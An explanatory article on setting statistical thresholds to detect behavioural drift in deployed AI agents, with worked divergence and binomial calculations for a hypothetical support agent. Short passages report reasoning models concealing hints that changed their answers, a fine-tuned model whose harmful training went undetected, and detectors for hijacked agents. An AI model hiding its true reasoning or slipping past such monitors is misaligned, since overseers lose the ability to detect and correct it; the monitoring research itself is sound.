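# Statistical Thresholds for Detecting Drift in Deployed AI Agents

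## What does it mean for a deployed agent to drift, and what does a threshold decide?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a database query or an email function, and acting on the results. A deployed agent may start to call different tools, fail more often or cost more per request than it did when its operator approved it. Drift is a lasting change in the distribution of the agent's behaviour relative to a baseline, which is a record of accepted behaviour. Because agents also vary from one run to the next when nothing about them has changed, some deviation from the baseline is always present, and the operator has to decide how much to tolerate. The threshold is the number that sets this limit, and the operator flags the agent for review or remediation when the deviation exceeds it.

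Engineers have monitored ordinary deployed software for decades, but practices for monitoring AI systems are less settled. Drawing on a literature review and three workshops run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) found in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that best practices, validated methods and even common terminology are still at an early stage.

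### What an agent does and what it records

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that retrieves a support ticket, looks up the customer's account, drafts a reply, checks the draft against a policy and sends it. The language model chooses each action based on the previous ones, instead of following a sequence that a programmer fixed in advance. A run is one execution of the agent, from request to final answer, and can take from a handful of steps to thousands.

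An agent's telemetry is the data recorded during a run. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and categorized what agent logs may contain. Logs can include the inputs and results of each operation (prompts, tool arguments, replies), along with quantities such as latency, token use and cost. Some also include the model's written reasoning, the permissions under which it acted, and the state of the wider workflow. Many systems follow the conventions of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. These conventions represent each agent invocation, model call and tool call as a "span", one timed step in a trace of the run (*Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*, 2026). *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) reports 64 spans for a representative run of its SQL assistant.

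To look for drift, the operator reduces these records to a few quantities and tracks them over time. *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, a guidance page from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says that latency and error rates are necessary but insufficient because subtle drift appears first in behaviour. It recommends recording how many reasoning iterations an agent needs and how often it selects each tool, escalates to a human and completes the task.

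### Why identical requests produce different runs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, normally drawing each at random from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. On many models the operator can set it to zero, but some variation remains. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. Providers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the other requests in the batch slightly alter the computed probabilities. Successive requests may also go to different hardware. In an agent, a small difference can grow because the output of an early step becomes part of the context for every later one.

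In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured the combined effect by running six models on 19 tasks ten times each, for a total of 1,140 runs. The tools were simulations that always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the model. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequences of tools scored 0.87 on average and the arguments passed to the tools scored 0.69. The final texts matched exactly in under 5% of cases. Arguments were less consistent for ambiguous requests (0.52) than for well-specified ones (0.72).

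These were older models at a temperature of 1, but newer ones have the same problem. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times per task, with the temperature at zero wherever the provider allowed it. Their measure of consistency is 1 when an agent always succeeds or always fails at a task and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Scores were still modest throughout, including on a benchmark of simulated customer-service work.

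An operator should therefore expect two samples from an unchanged agent to differ. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) describes a null test for measuring this difference. The test compares two independent samples from the same model as if one were suspect, and treats the gap between them as a measure of noise. Without such a test, Kaplan argues, nobody can tell whether a rise in a misbehaviour rate from 0.4% to 0.9% is real.

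### Where lasting change comes from

An agent's behaviour depends on its model, prompt, settings, tools and memory, as well as the documents it retrieves and the requests users send. A lasting change in any of these can cause drift, and the operator controls only some of them.

The model an agent runs on often belongs to another company. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) note in *Recursive Governance* that a provider can change the model or its safety tuning on its own schedule, so an agent validated yesterday may run on different weights today. It is hard to tell from outside how often this happens. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints (addresses at which providers serve a model) every hour for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes. They had no ground truth, and their test cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or serving software. Of the providers they contacted,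 two did not answer and two declined to give details, though one of those that declined said it makes changes regularly.

An agent can also drift while its model stays unchanged. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced complaints about its coding agent in spring 2026 to three changes it had made. It had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, introduced a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for over an hour, and added a prompt instruction that capped the length of replies. The API that outside developers use was unaffected. Each change affected a different portion of traffic on different dates. At first, Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and its internal evaluations did not reproduce the problems.

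The tools an agent uses can also change. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, repeatedly probed 59 real tools that agents can reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. Over eleven weeks, seven of the tools stopped matching their recorded responses, although their version numbers did not change. An edit that doesn't change what a tool does may still affect an agent, because the model chooses tools by reading their descriptions. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) studies such edits, including renamed parameters and revised descriptions, as a cause of failed calls.

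Many agents look up documents before they act, so a revised policy manual or a growing archive can change what they do. Narayanan and Nagaraj note that a third party may control these collections. An agent's memory can also change its behavior, but the agent accumulates that material itself. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with stored preferences, such as impatience or cost-consciousness, in contexts where those preferences did not apply. The preferences degraded tool-call parameters in all eight models, at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral memories.

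Finally, the agent may stay the same while its users ask for different things. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tracked safety violations in agents that handled a stream of emails. Violations rose over time in an agent with memory, but they also rose in an agent without memory because the emails had changed, so the increase could not be attributed to memory alone. Drift in the telemetry is a reason for the operator to look for a cause, but it does not identify the cause by itself.

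### Drift, single failures and harm

Drift is a property of many runs. If a tool times out and one customer gets no answer, that run has failed. *When Agentic Executions Fail* covers how to find such faults within a single trace. If the share of runs that end this way rises and stays high, the agent has drifted. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, makes the same distinction between an isolated error and a change of regime.

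Conversely, a distribution can shift even when no single run looks wrong, and this is the stronger reason to monitor distributions. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) reports such a case from a deployed system. A data source switched without notice from percentages to decimals, so that 75 became 0.75. A monitoring agent that reviewed the logs in batches detected the shift in the distribution of values.

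Drift is also distinct from harm, although some papers define it as harmful. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), for example, defines it as progressive degradation. A neutral definition suits a threshold better, because tool calls and costs can show that behaviour has changed without showing that anyone is worse off. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, measures drift between two versions of a system as the probability that they choose different outcomes, such as answering or escalating, for the same request. These differences may be improvements, so the operator can inspect the affected requests without counting them as failures. *DriftGuard* (2026) also scores a change in an agent's next action separately from any effect on security or task success.

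Yagubyan's data suggest that the distinction matters in practice. When tool sequences were highly consistent, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when they were not. Variation in the arguments had no detectable relation to correctness. A monitor that treated both kinds of variation alike would often flag rephrased search queries.

### The decision in five parts

Suppose a hypothetical customer-support agent has four tools, which let it search help articles, read customer records, edit those records and send messages. The example uses round numbers to make later calculations easy to follow.

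Deciding whether to flag drift requires a baseline. For example, during a period the operator considers acceptable, 5% of the agent's runs might end in a tool error, and its tool calls might be 60% search, 25% read, 10% write and 5% send. A real operator has to estimate these figures, and AWS advises collecting them over two to four weeks. The operator also has to choose which period to use as the baseline, especially after a deliberate model update.

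The operator then examines a window of recent behaviour. For the support agent, the operator uses the latest 200 runs to check the error rate and the latest 200 tool calls to check the tool mix. A larger window averages out more random variation but takes longer to fill.

A deviation statistic expresses the difference between the window and the baseline as a single number. For errors, the observed rate minus the baseline rate is enough. The tool mix needs a formula that combines four differences.

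A monitor flags the agent when that number exceeds the threshold. In Xie's notation for continuous monitoring, each completed interaction yields a score Z, the statistic W<sub>t</sub> summarises the scores up to time t, and the alarm comes at the first t for which W<sub>t</sub> > b. The operator chooses the threshold b to limit alarms while the agent still behaves as it did in the reference period.

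The last step is the response, for which Xie mentions recalibration, a fallback system, an audit, human review and the suspension of a feature. AWS would send performance anomalies to automated investigation and behavioural ones to a human, and would escalate anything relevant to security immediately. The threshold should depend on the response, because mistakenly suspending a feature does far more harm than mistakenly asking someone to read ten transcripts.

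In Rath's simulated monitor, for example, the baseline is the first 20 interactions and each window covers 50. The statistic is a stability index between 0 and 1, so here low values suggest drift. The monitor declares drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows. One of the simulated responses is to clear the agent's accumulated context and restart the agent from its original prompts.

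### False alarms and missed drift

Two changes to the support agent will serve as test cases. In one, its error rate rises from 5% to 10%. In the other, its tool mix shifts to 50% search, 25% read, 15% write and 10% send. The rise in errors is clearly bad, but the new tool mix is harder to judge because the agent may be resolving more requests by itself, or it may be altering records and contacting customers when it should not.

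The operator sees only the window, never the true rates behind it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats the equivalent problem for a single model as a test between two hypotheses, "no change" and "change", which a detector can get wrong in two ways. For an agent, the possibilities are these:

| | No flag | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| **No drift** | Correctly left alone | False alarm (false positive) |
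| **Drift** | Missed drift (false negative) | Correctly flagged |

A false alarm occurs when the support agent's true error rate is still 5% but the latest 200 runs contain, by chance, enough errors to cross the threshold. The false alarm budget, written α (alpha), is the rate of false alarms that the operator accepts in advance. Missed drift occurs when the true error rate has risen to 10% but the window contains too few errors to cross the threshold. Power is the probability that a given real change leads to a flag. It depends on the change, so a threshold that usually flags a doubled error rate may rarely flag a slight increase. For a fixed window and statistic, a higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more drift.

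Some drift goes undetected at any threshold because it does not change the statistic. RADE's measure, for instance, stays the same when the content of an answer changes but the system still answers. In a more surprising case, Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice and found that, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained on correct advice. With its reasoning switched off, the same model shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice grew.

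When the operator checks repeatedly, a change that goes undetected in one window may still be flagged in the next. The important measure is then the detection delay, which is the number of runs or steps between the start of drift and the flag. If the support agent's error rate doubles halfway through a window, that window mixes runs from before and after the change, and the flag may not come until a later window consists mostly of runs from after it.

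## How is telemetry turned into a measure of deviation?

Telemetry mixes several kinds of data, and each kind needs its own deviation statistic. An error either happens or doesn't, a tool call falls into one of several categories, latency and cost are quantities, and the agent's reasoning is text. According to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing language models with repeated queries, commercial monitoring tools have converged on the population stability index (PSI) for categories and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance for continuous quantities. Research on agents adds several other statistics. In the formulas below, q is a share in the baseline and p is the same share in the window.

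### Changes in a rate

When the support agent's error rate rises from q = 5% to p = 10%, the difference, p − q, is 5 percentage points and the relative change, (p − q)/q, is 100%. A rise from 50% to 55% has the same difference but a relative change of only 10%, so the operator has to decide which measure matters.

Another option is to divide the difference by the natural spread of a yes-or-no outcome at the baseline rate:

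|p − q| / √(q(1 − q))

du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, propose this "effect size" for banks, which need to know whether current applicants still resemble the ones behind their credit models. For the support agent it comes to 0.05/√(0.05 × 0.95), or about 0.23. The number of runs does not appear in the formula. The result therefore describes how large the change is and leaves open whether it could be chance.

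An overall rate can also hide a severe change in a small group. Suppose refund requests make up 5% of the support agent's runs, and the error rate on them jumps from 5% to 50%. The overall rate rises only from 5% to 7.25%, or four or five extra errors in a window of 200 runs. Changes in different groups can also cancel out. Du Pisanie and colleagues simulate a population in which two attributes of the borrowers shift in opposite directions while the average risk of default stays almost the same. Tracking each type of request separately would expose both problems, but a window of 200 runs contains only about ten refund requests, which gives only a rough estimate of their error rate.

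### Changes in the tool mix

The tool mix has four shares, and their differences always add up to zero because one tool's gain is another's loss. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence gets around this by using ratios:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q)

The sum runs over the tools. KL is zero when the two mixes are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so the divergence of the new mix from the old generally differs from that of the old from the new.

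The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) removes the asymmetry. It compares each mix with their midpoint, m = (p + q)/2, and averages the two results:

JS = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

PSI is symmetric too:

PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p/q)

*Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, notes that this equals the sum of the KL divergences in both directions.

The support agent's shift works out as follows, with natural logarithms:

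| Tool | Baseline q | Window p | KL term | JS term | PSI term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.091 | 0.002 | 0.018 |
| Read | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Write | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.061 | 0.003 | 0.020 |
| Send | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.069 | 0.004 | 0.035 |
| **Total** | 1 | 1 | **0.039** | **0.009** | **0.073** |

KL in the other direction is 0.034, and the two directions sum to the PSI of 0.073 (0.039 + 0.034). Sending messages accounts for only 5% of baseline calls but contributes almost half of the PSI.

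The three totals differ greatly in size but carry much the same information. *Sharp Concentration Inequalities for the Centered Relative Entropy* (2021) notes that divergences of this family behave like the chi-squared statistic, Σ (p − q)²/q, when the change is small. KL is then about half of that sum, JS an eighth and PSI the whole, so the ratio KL : JS : PSI is roughly 4 : 1 : 8, which is close to the ratio in the table.

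### Units and missing categories

Natural logarithms give results in nats, and base-2 logarithms give results in bits. A value in bits is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, times the same value in nats, so the KL divergence of 0.039 nats is 0.056 bits and the JS divergence of 0.009 nats is 0.013 bits. Some authors also take a square root. Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, describe a Microsoft system that compares users' requests with the company's test sets. They use the square root of the JS divergence in bits, which ranges from 0 to 1. On that scale the support agent's shift is 0.114, over twelve times the figure in nats.

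A threshold copied from a paper into software that uses a different logarithm base may never be crossed. *Qualixar OS* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, suspends an AI judge when the JS divergence of its scores from a reference exceeds 0.877. JS divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.693, in nats, so this threshold makes sense only in bits. Even in bits it is extreme, because the judge is suspended only if the two score distributions overlap by less than about an eighth.

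The choice between divergences matters most when a tool is rare or new. If the window contains calls to a tool that the baseline lacks, both PSI and KL(p‖q) are infinite. A common remedy is to give the missing tool a tiny baseline share, but the result then depends on the share chosen. If a new tool accounts for 5% of the calls in the window, a baseline share of 0.1% adds 0.19 to the PSI, and a share of 0.01% adds 0.31.

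JS stays finite, and the same new tool adds 0.017 nats to it. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that a single rare category can dominate PSI and trigger false alarms, but also notes that the upper limit on JS makes it less sensitive. Levit and colleagues nevertheless chose JS over several other distances because it responds strongly when a category is present in one distribution and absent from the other.

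A monitor can miss unusual behavior if it ignores tools that are not on its list. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a representation that counts only the tools in the training data, so a run that uses none of them becomes a row of zeros, however unusual it is. Counting unlisted tools in an "other" category avoids this.

### Why divergence is above zero without drift

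The shares so far have been exact, but an operator has to estimate them from a window of calls. If the support agent hasn't changed, 200 calls should contain about 120 searches, 50 reads, 20 writes and 10 sends. A window with 110, 54, 23 and 13 would be unremarkable, yet its KL divergence from the baseline is 0.006 nats. Because KL cannot be negative, chance deviations raise the average over many windows instead of cancelling out.

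The size of the effect follows from the chi-squared approximation. For a tool with baseline share q, the average squared error of its share in a window of n independent calls is q(1 − q)/n. Dividing by q leaves (1 − q)/n. Summed over k tools whose shares add up to 1, this gives (k − 1)/n, and KL is about half of it:

average KL without drift ≈ (k − 1)/(2n)

Agrawal (2019) gives the exact form of this result in *Finite-Sample Concentration of the Multinomial in Relative Entropy*. As n grows, the distribution of 2n times the KL divergence approaches a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which has a mean of k − 1. For any finite n, the average KL divergence is at most (k − 1)/n.

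With four tools and 200 calls, an unchanged agent has an average KL divergence of 3/400, or 0.0075 nats, about a fifth of the 0.039 nats that the support agent's real shift produces. With twenty tools and the same number of calls, an unchanged agent would average roughly 0.048 nats, more than that real shift. The same KL value can therefore indicate drift in one agent and only sampling noise in another. These figures are only a guide, since calls within a run depend on one another and the approximation is poor for tools with very few expected calls.

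The formula also assumes that the operator knows the baseline exactly. A baseline estimated from a sample adds noise. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) reports that in this case, PSI without drift behaves like (1/n + 1/m) times a chi-squared variable with k − 1 degrees of freedom, where m is the size of the baseline sample. Without drift, two samples of 200 calls give an average PSI of 0.03, two-fifths of the value for the real shift. A baseline of 2,000 calls lowers the average to 0.0165, but even an unlimited baseline cannot lower it below 0.015, because the window still has only 200 calls.

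JS has the same problem. Shade and Altmann (2023), in *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts*, write JS as the entropy of the midpoint minus the average entropy of the two distributions, where entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads over its categories. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) explains that entropy estimated from n observations comes out too low by about (k − 1)/(2n). The midpoint pools both samples, so its estimate is too low by only half as much, and JS comes out too high by about (k − 1)/(4n). With 200 calls on each side, this bias is 0.004 nats, compared with 0.009 for the real shift.

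An operator can estimate this bias by resampling the data and then subtract it, as *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) proposes for JS. When there is no drift, the corrected statistic averages close to zero, but it still varies from window to window, so it needs a threshold.

### What tool counts leave out

An agent's behaviour can change a lot while its tool frequencies stay the same. The support agent might normally read a customer's record before editing it. If it starts to edit first and read afterwards, or edits the wrong customer's record, its tool frequencies don't change. *DriftGuard* splits changes in an agent's actions into tool selection, arguments and how the calls are organised, and tool frequencies cover only tool selection.

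The operator can include order by counting pairs of consecutive calls. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a governance framework from the bank Barclays, applies JS to the order of an agent's events as well as their frequency. It also keeps a separate baseline for each of the agent's goals.

But more detail also means more noise. Four tools form 16 possible pairs, so with 200 observed pairs the average KL without drift rises from 0.0075 to about 0.038 nats, almost as large as the KL from the real shift in the tool mix. Arguments are harder still, because they can take any number of values. The operator usually has to group them first, for example by refund size, which hides changes within each group.

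### Latency and cost

Latency and cost have no natural categories. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance compares cumulative shares instead. For each latency x, F<sub>q</sub>(x) is the share of baseline runs that finish within x seconds, and F<sub>p</sub>(x) is the same share in the window. The distance is the largest gap between the two:

D = max |F<sub>p</sub>(x) − F<sub>q</sub>(x)|

If 80% of the support agent's runs used to finish within ten seconds and only 65% do now, D is at least 0.15.

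This statistic is insensitive to changes at the extremes. Suppose that 1% of runs go from taking ten seconds to hanging for ten minutes. Mean latency rises by 5.9 seconds, but D is at most 0.01. An operator who worries about hung runs or runaway bills would do better to track the share of runs above a fixed limit.

*MI9* uses the Mann-Whitney U test for response times and resource use. The test checks whether values from the window tend to be higher or lower than those from the baseline. It can miss a change in which quick runs get quicker and slow runs get slower.

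As du Pisanie and colleagues point out, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance also requires ordered categories, and tools have no natural order. The distance between the support agent's two mixes is 0.10 when the tools are listed as search, read, write and send, but 0.05 when they are listed as write, search, send and read.

### Several measures together

Some changes are visible only in the relation between measures. Runs with more steps usually cost more, so a rise in both may just mean harder requests. A rise in cost without extra steps is stranger. The Mahalanobis distance, which dates from 1936, takes such correlations into account:

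D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the list of current measurements, μ is the list of their baseline averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each measure varies and how the measures vary together. Suppose step count and cost have a correlation of 0.9. The distance is about 2.1 if both rise by two standard deviations, but about 4.6 if cost rises by that much while step count stays at its average.

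Σ has to be estimated from the baseline data, and the number of values to estimate grows quickly with the number of measures. Twelve measures require 78 variances and covariances. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar situations in reinforcement learning, lists the method's main limitations as sensitivity to this estimate and the assumption that the data form a roughly elliptical cloud. Cost data with a few very expensive runs do not fit that assumption. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026), which uses the distance in a control system, adds a small constant to the diagonal of Σ to stabilise the calculation. It also leaves out the square root, so its values are not comparable with those from the formula above.

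Like the divergences, the Mahalanobis distance doesn't show the direction of a change. A fall in cost raises it as much as an equal rise in cost would, and the total alone doesn't show which measure is responsible.

### Written reasoning

An agent's decisions may stay the same while its stated reasons change. Narayanan and Nagaraj give the example of a credit agent that still approves 73% of applications but now for different reasons, which someone could exploit. A monitor that tracks only approvals would not detect this change.

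*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) cautions that measures of word overlap between texts count a paraphrase as drift and can miss subtle changes in meaning. An alternative is an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions.

Narayanan and Nagaraj join the reasoning steps of each run into one text and embed it. They average the vectors of the approved runs to get g and those of the latest runs to get v, and then calculate the cosine distance:

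D = 1 − (g · v)/(‖g‖ ‖v‖)

The distance is 0 if the two averages point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. It also has noise proportional to 1/N + 1/M, where N is the number of approved runs and M is the number of recent runs. The tests of this method used synthetic vectors and no real reasoning.

Because of averaging, this statistic barely responds when only a small minority of runs change. Suppose that all the baseline runs reason alike, and 5% of recent runs switch to unrelated reasoning, with embeddings at right angles to the rest. The cosine distance between the averages is then only 0.0014. Averaging can also hide a change within a single run. The embedding model that Shade and Altmann used accepts at most 256 tokens, so they split longer texts into pieces and averaged the results. One odd step in a long chain of reasoning would have little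 effect on the average.

Embeddings respond to the form of a text as well as its meaning. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026), a monitor for coding agents, compares users' prompts with short descriptions of good and bad behaviour. When the descriptions were abstract maxims, the monitor ranked a deviating prompt above an acceptable one 51% of the time, no better than chance. Rewriting them as concrete sentences that resembled the prompts, with no other change, raised the figure to 79%. A new prompt template that changes how an agent phrases its reasoning could also register as drift.

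Even a perfect measure of the text would not measure the computation behind the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with planted hints, such as a suggested answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Stable reasoning text is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed, and an operator who can record only final answers has even less evidence. Narayanan and Nagaraj accept this limitation and treat a large, lasting shift in the text as a reason for review.

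### Composite scores

Several statistics can be combined into one score. Rath's stability index, for example, averages 12 measures in four groups, with weights of 0.30 for consistent responses, 0.25 for tool use, 0.25 for coordination between agents and 0.20 for behavioural limits such as output length and human intervention. Each measure must first be rescaled to between 0 and 1. Like the choice of weights, the choice of rescaling method is a judgement, because some measures, such as KL divergence, have no upper limit.

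The weights determine what the index can detect. Each tool measure carries a third of 0.25, so if one collapses completely, a perfect index falls from 1 to 0.92. If all three collapse, it falls to Rath's threshold of 0.75 but not below it. In his simulations the index starts at about 0.94, so a total breakdown of tool use would probably push it below the threshold, but the failure of any single measure would not.

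Levit and colleagues set their weights more carefully. Their score covers 21 features of users' requests, such as intent and formality. Experts set each feature's weight, which is then reduced if the feature overlaps with earlier ones, down to a fifth if an earlier one fully predicts it. Before averaging, they rescale each distance by comparing it with the distance after a random shuffle of the categories, so that 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. For the support agent's tool mix this gives 0.72, which falls in the range they label "good", even though the agent now sends twice as many messages. A random shuffle is a much looser standard than the normal variation of an unchanged agent.

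Taking the largest deviation instead of the average keeps a large change from being diluted. du Pisanie and colleagues describe both methods for categories. For the support agent, about four-fifths of their weighted average comes from the fall in searches, the most common call. Their maximum, which uses relative changes, comes from the doubling of sent messages. They warn that the maximum is too sensitive when there are many small categories.

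Which is better depends on how the drift is spread across channels. Suppose a monitor has 12 independent channels, each scaled so its normal variation has a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how often an unchanged agent would score at least as high as a drifted agent typically does, for each kind of drift.

| Drift | Average of the channels | Largest channel |
|---|---|---|
| One channel rises by 4 | 12% of windows | 0.04% of windows |
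| All twelve rise by 1 | 0.03% of windows | 5% of windows |

Averaging the channels nearly hides a large change in one of them, while taking the maximum makes a small change in every channel look fairly ordinary. *Nautilus Compass* compromises by basing its score on the three closest descriptions of good behaviour. Wang found that averaging all the descriptions produced something generic, and that using only the closest match was too noisy. The monitor also lists those three descriptions with each alert, which gives the reviewer a place to start.

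## How is a threshold calculated for a single check?

To set a threshold, the operator needs to know how large the deviation statistic gets when the agent has not changed. The operator usually finds the statistic's distribution without drift, called the null distribution, and sets the threshold at its 1 − α quantile, the value that only a share α of windows exceeds. With a false alarm budget of α = 5%, an unchanged agent crosses the threshold in one window out of twenty on average. This rate applies to a single check, and an operator who checks every day runs the same risk each day.

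The hard part is finding the null distribution. The operator can calculate it exactly for a simple error count. For other statistics, the operator can use large-sample approximations, bounds that hold for any distribution, or methods that resample the agent's own records.

### The error rate

The hypothetical support agent fails in 5% of runs, and the operator examines 200 of them. If the runs are independent, the number of errors X follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of at least c errors is

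P(X ≥ c) = Σ C(200, x) × 0.05<sup>x</sup> × 0.95<sup>200−x</sup>

where the sum runs from x = c to 200 and C(200, x) is the number of ways to choose x runs out of 200. The average is 10 errors. An unchanged agent produces 15 or more in 7.8% of windows and 16 or more in 4.4%, so the operator flags the agent at 16 errors, an observed rate of 8%. Errors come in whole numbers, so no threshold uses up the 5% budget exactly.

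A normal approximation gives the same answer here. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95), or 3.08, and 95% of a normal distribution lies below its mean plus 1.645 standard deviations. That puts the limit at 15.07 errors, which rounds up to 16.

A fall in errors can also matter, for instance if the agent has stopped calling a tool that often fails. To detect both rises and falls, the operator can divide the budget between them and flag the agent at 17 or more errors or at 3 or fewer. This rule flags an unchanged agent in 3.3% of windows.

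The exact calculation works because each run either fails or does not. Other scores are less convenient. If another model rates the support agent's answers between 0 and 1, the operator may have no idea what distribution the ratings follow. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 covers any independent scores between 0 and 1. For an average over n runs, the probability of exceeding the true mean by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to α gives

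t = √(ln(1/α) / (2n))

For 200 runs and a 5% budget, t is 0.087. This puts the limit for the support agent's errors at about 13.7%, or 27.3 errors, so the operator would flag the agent only at 28 or more.

This threshold is so high because the inequality allows for the worst case, in which half the scores are 0 and half are 1. The variance is then 0.25, whereas errors at a rate of 5% have a variance of only 0.0475. A sharper bound uses the baseline mean, q. The probability that the observed rate reaches x is at most exp(−n × KL), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of a Bernoulli distribution with mean x from one with mean q. This bound gives a threshold of 19 errors. The table compares the three methods on the support agent, including when its true error rate has doubled to 10%.

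| Method | Errors needed for a flag | False alarms | Windows flagged after the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 16 | 4.4% | 86% |
| Bound using the baseline rate | 19 | 0.6% | 63% |
| Hoeffding | 28 | about 1 in a million | 4% |

A threshold set with Hoeffding's inequality keeps the false alarm rate within the chosen limit, but it misses nearly every doubling of the error rate. It makes sense only when the operator knows nothing about the scores except their range. Even then, the runs must be independent. If a shared database goes down for ten minutes, many runs fail together, and neither the binomial calculation nor the two bounds apply.

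So far we have assumed that the baseline rate is exactly 5%. If that rate is estimated from a sample of 200 runs, it also varies by chance. Suppose the true rate was 6.5% and the baseline sample happened to show 5%, an error of less than one standard deviation. The unchanged agent would then reach 16 errors in 23% of windows.

To allow for this, the operator can compare the two error counts directly. With a true error rate of 5%, the difference in errors between two samples of 200 has a standard deviation of √19, or about 4.4. Flagging the agent when the window contains at least eight more errors than the baseline gives a false alarm rate of about 4%. If the baseline had ten errors, the threshold is therefore 18 instead of 16.

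### The tool mix

An exact calculation for the tool mix would have to go through every way of dividing 200 calls among four tools, and there are more than a million. Most operators would use the chi-squared approximation instead. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) gives the multiplier for each divergence. If the baseline is known exactly and there is no drift, 2n times the KL divergence, n times the PSI and 8n times the JS divergence all approximately follow a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of categories.

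With four tools, there are three degrees of freedom, and Scribbr's *Chi square table* (2022) gives a 5% critical value of 7.815. Dividing 7.815 by each divergence's multiplier gives its threshold. If the baseline is itself a sample of m calls, n in the multipliers becomes nm/(n + m). With 200 calls in each sample, this is 100 instead of 200, so every threshold doubles.

Suppose that the latest window shows exactly the shifted mix from the earlier example, with 100 searches, 50 reads, 30 writes and 20 sends.

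| Statistic | Value for the shift | Threshold, baseline known exactly | Threshold, baseline of 200 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL (nats) | 0.0390 | 0.0195 | 0.0391 |
| JS (nats) | 0.0090 | 0.0049 | 0.0098 |
| PSI | 0.0732 | 0.0391 | 0.0782 |

With an exact baseline, the shift is well above the threshold on all three measures. By the PSI calculation, an unchanged agent would deviate this much in only 0.2% of windows. With a baseline of 200 calls, the same shift is just below the threshold on all three measures, by about 0.0001 on KL. A baseline of 230 calls would have been enough for the PSI to cross its threshold.

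Using the lower thresholds anyway would be a mistake. Ba simulated this error by drawing 10,000 pairs of samples with five categories and no drift. When the two samples were the same size, the known-baseline formula raised the false alarm rate from the intended 5% to about 32%. For the support agent's four tools, the rate would be 27%.

The approximation also requires enough data, commonly an expected count of at least five in every category. In Ba's simulations with five categories and the correct formula, the false alarm rate was 5.8% with 100 observations in each sample and 5.1% with 500. The support agent meets the five-count minimum because even its rarest tool has an expected count of ten, but an agent with forty tools, several of which it uses once a week, does not.

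### Fixed cut-offs for PSI

Many users of PSI skip these calculations and apply fixed cut-offs. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the cut-offs to a 1994 book on credit scoring by E. M. Lewis. In his example, a PSI below 0.10 needed no action, a value up to 0.25 called for investigation, and anything higher could mean rebuilding the credit model. Other fields have since adopted these cut-offs with small changes. *Metric Hub*, the catalogue for medical AI, describes values below 0.1 as a very slight change and values above 0.2 as significant.

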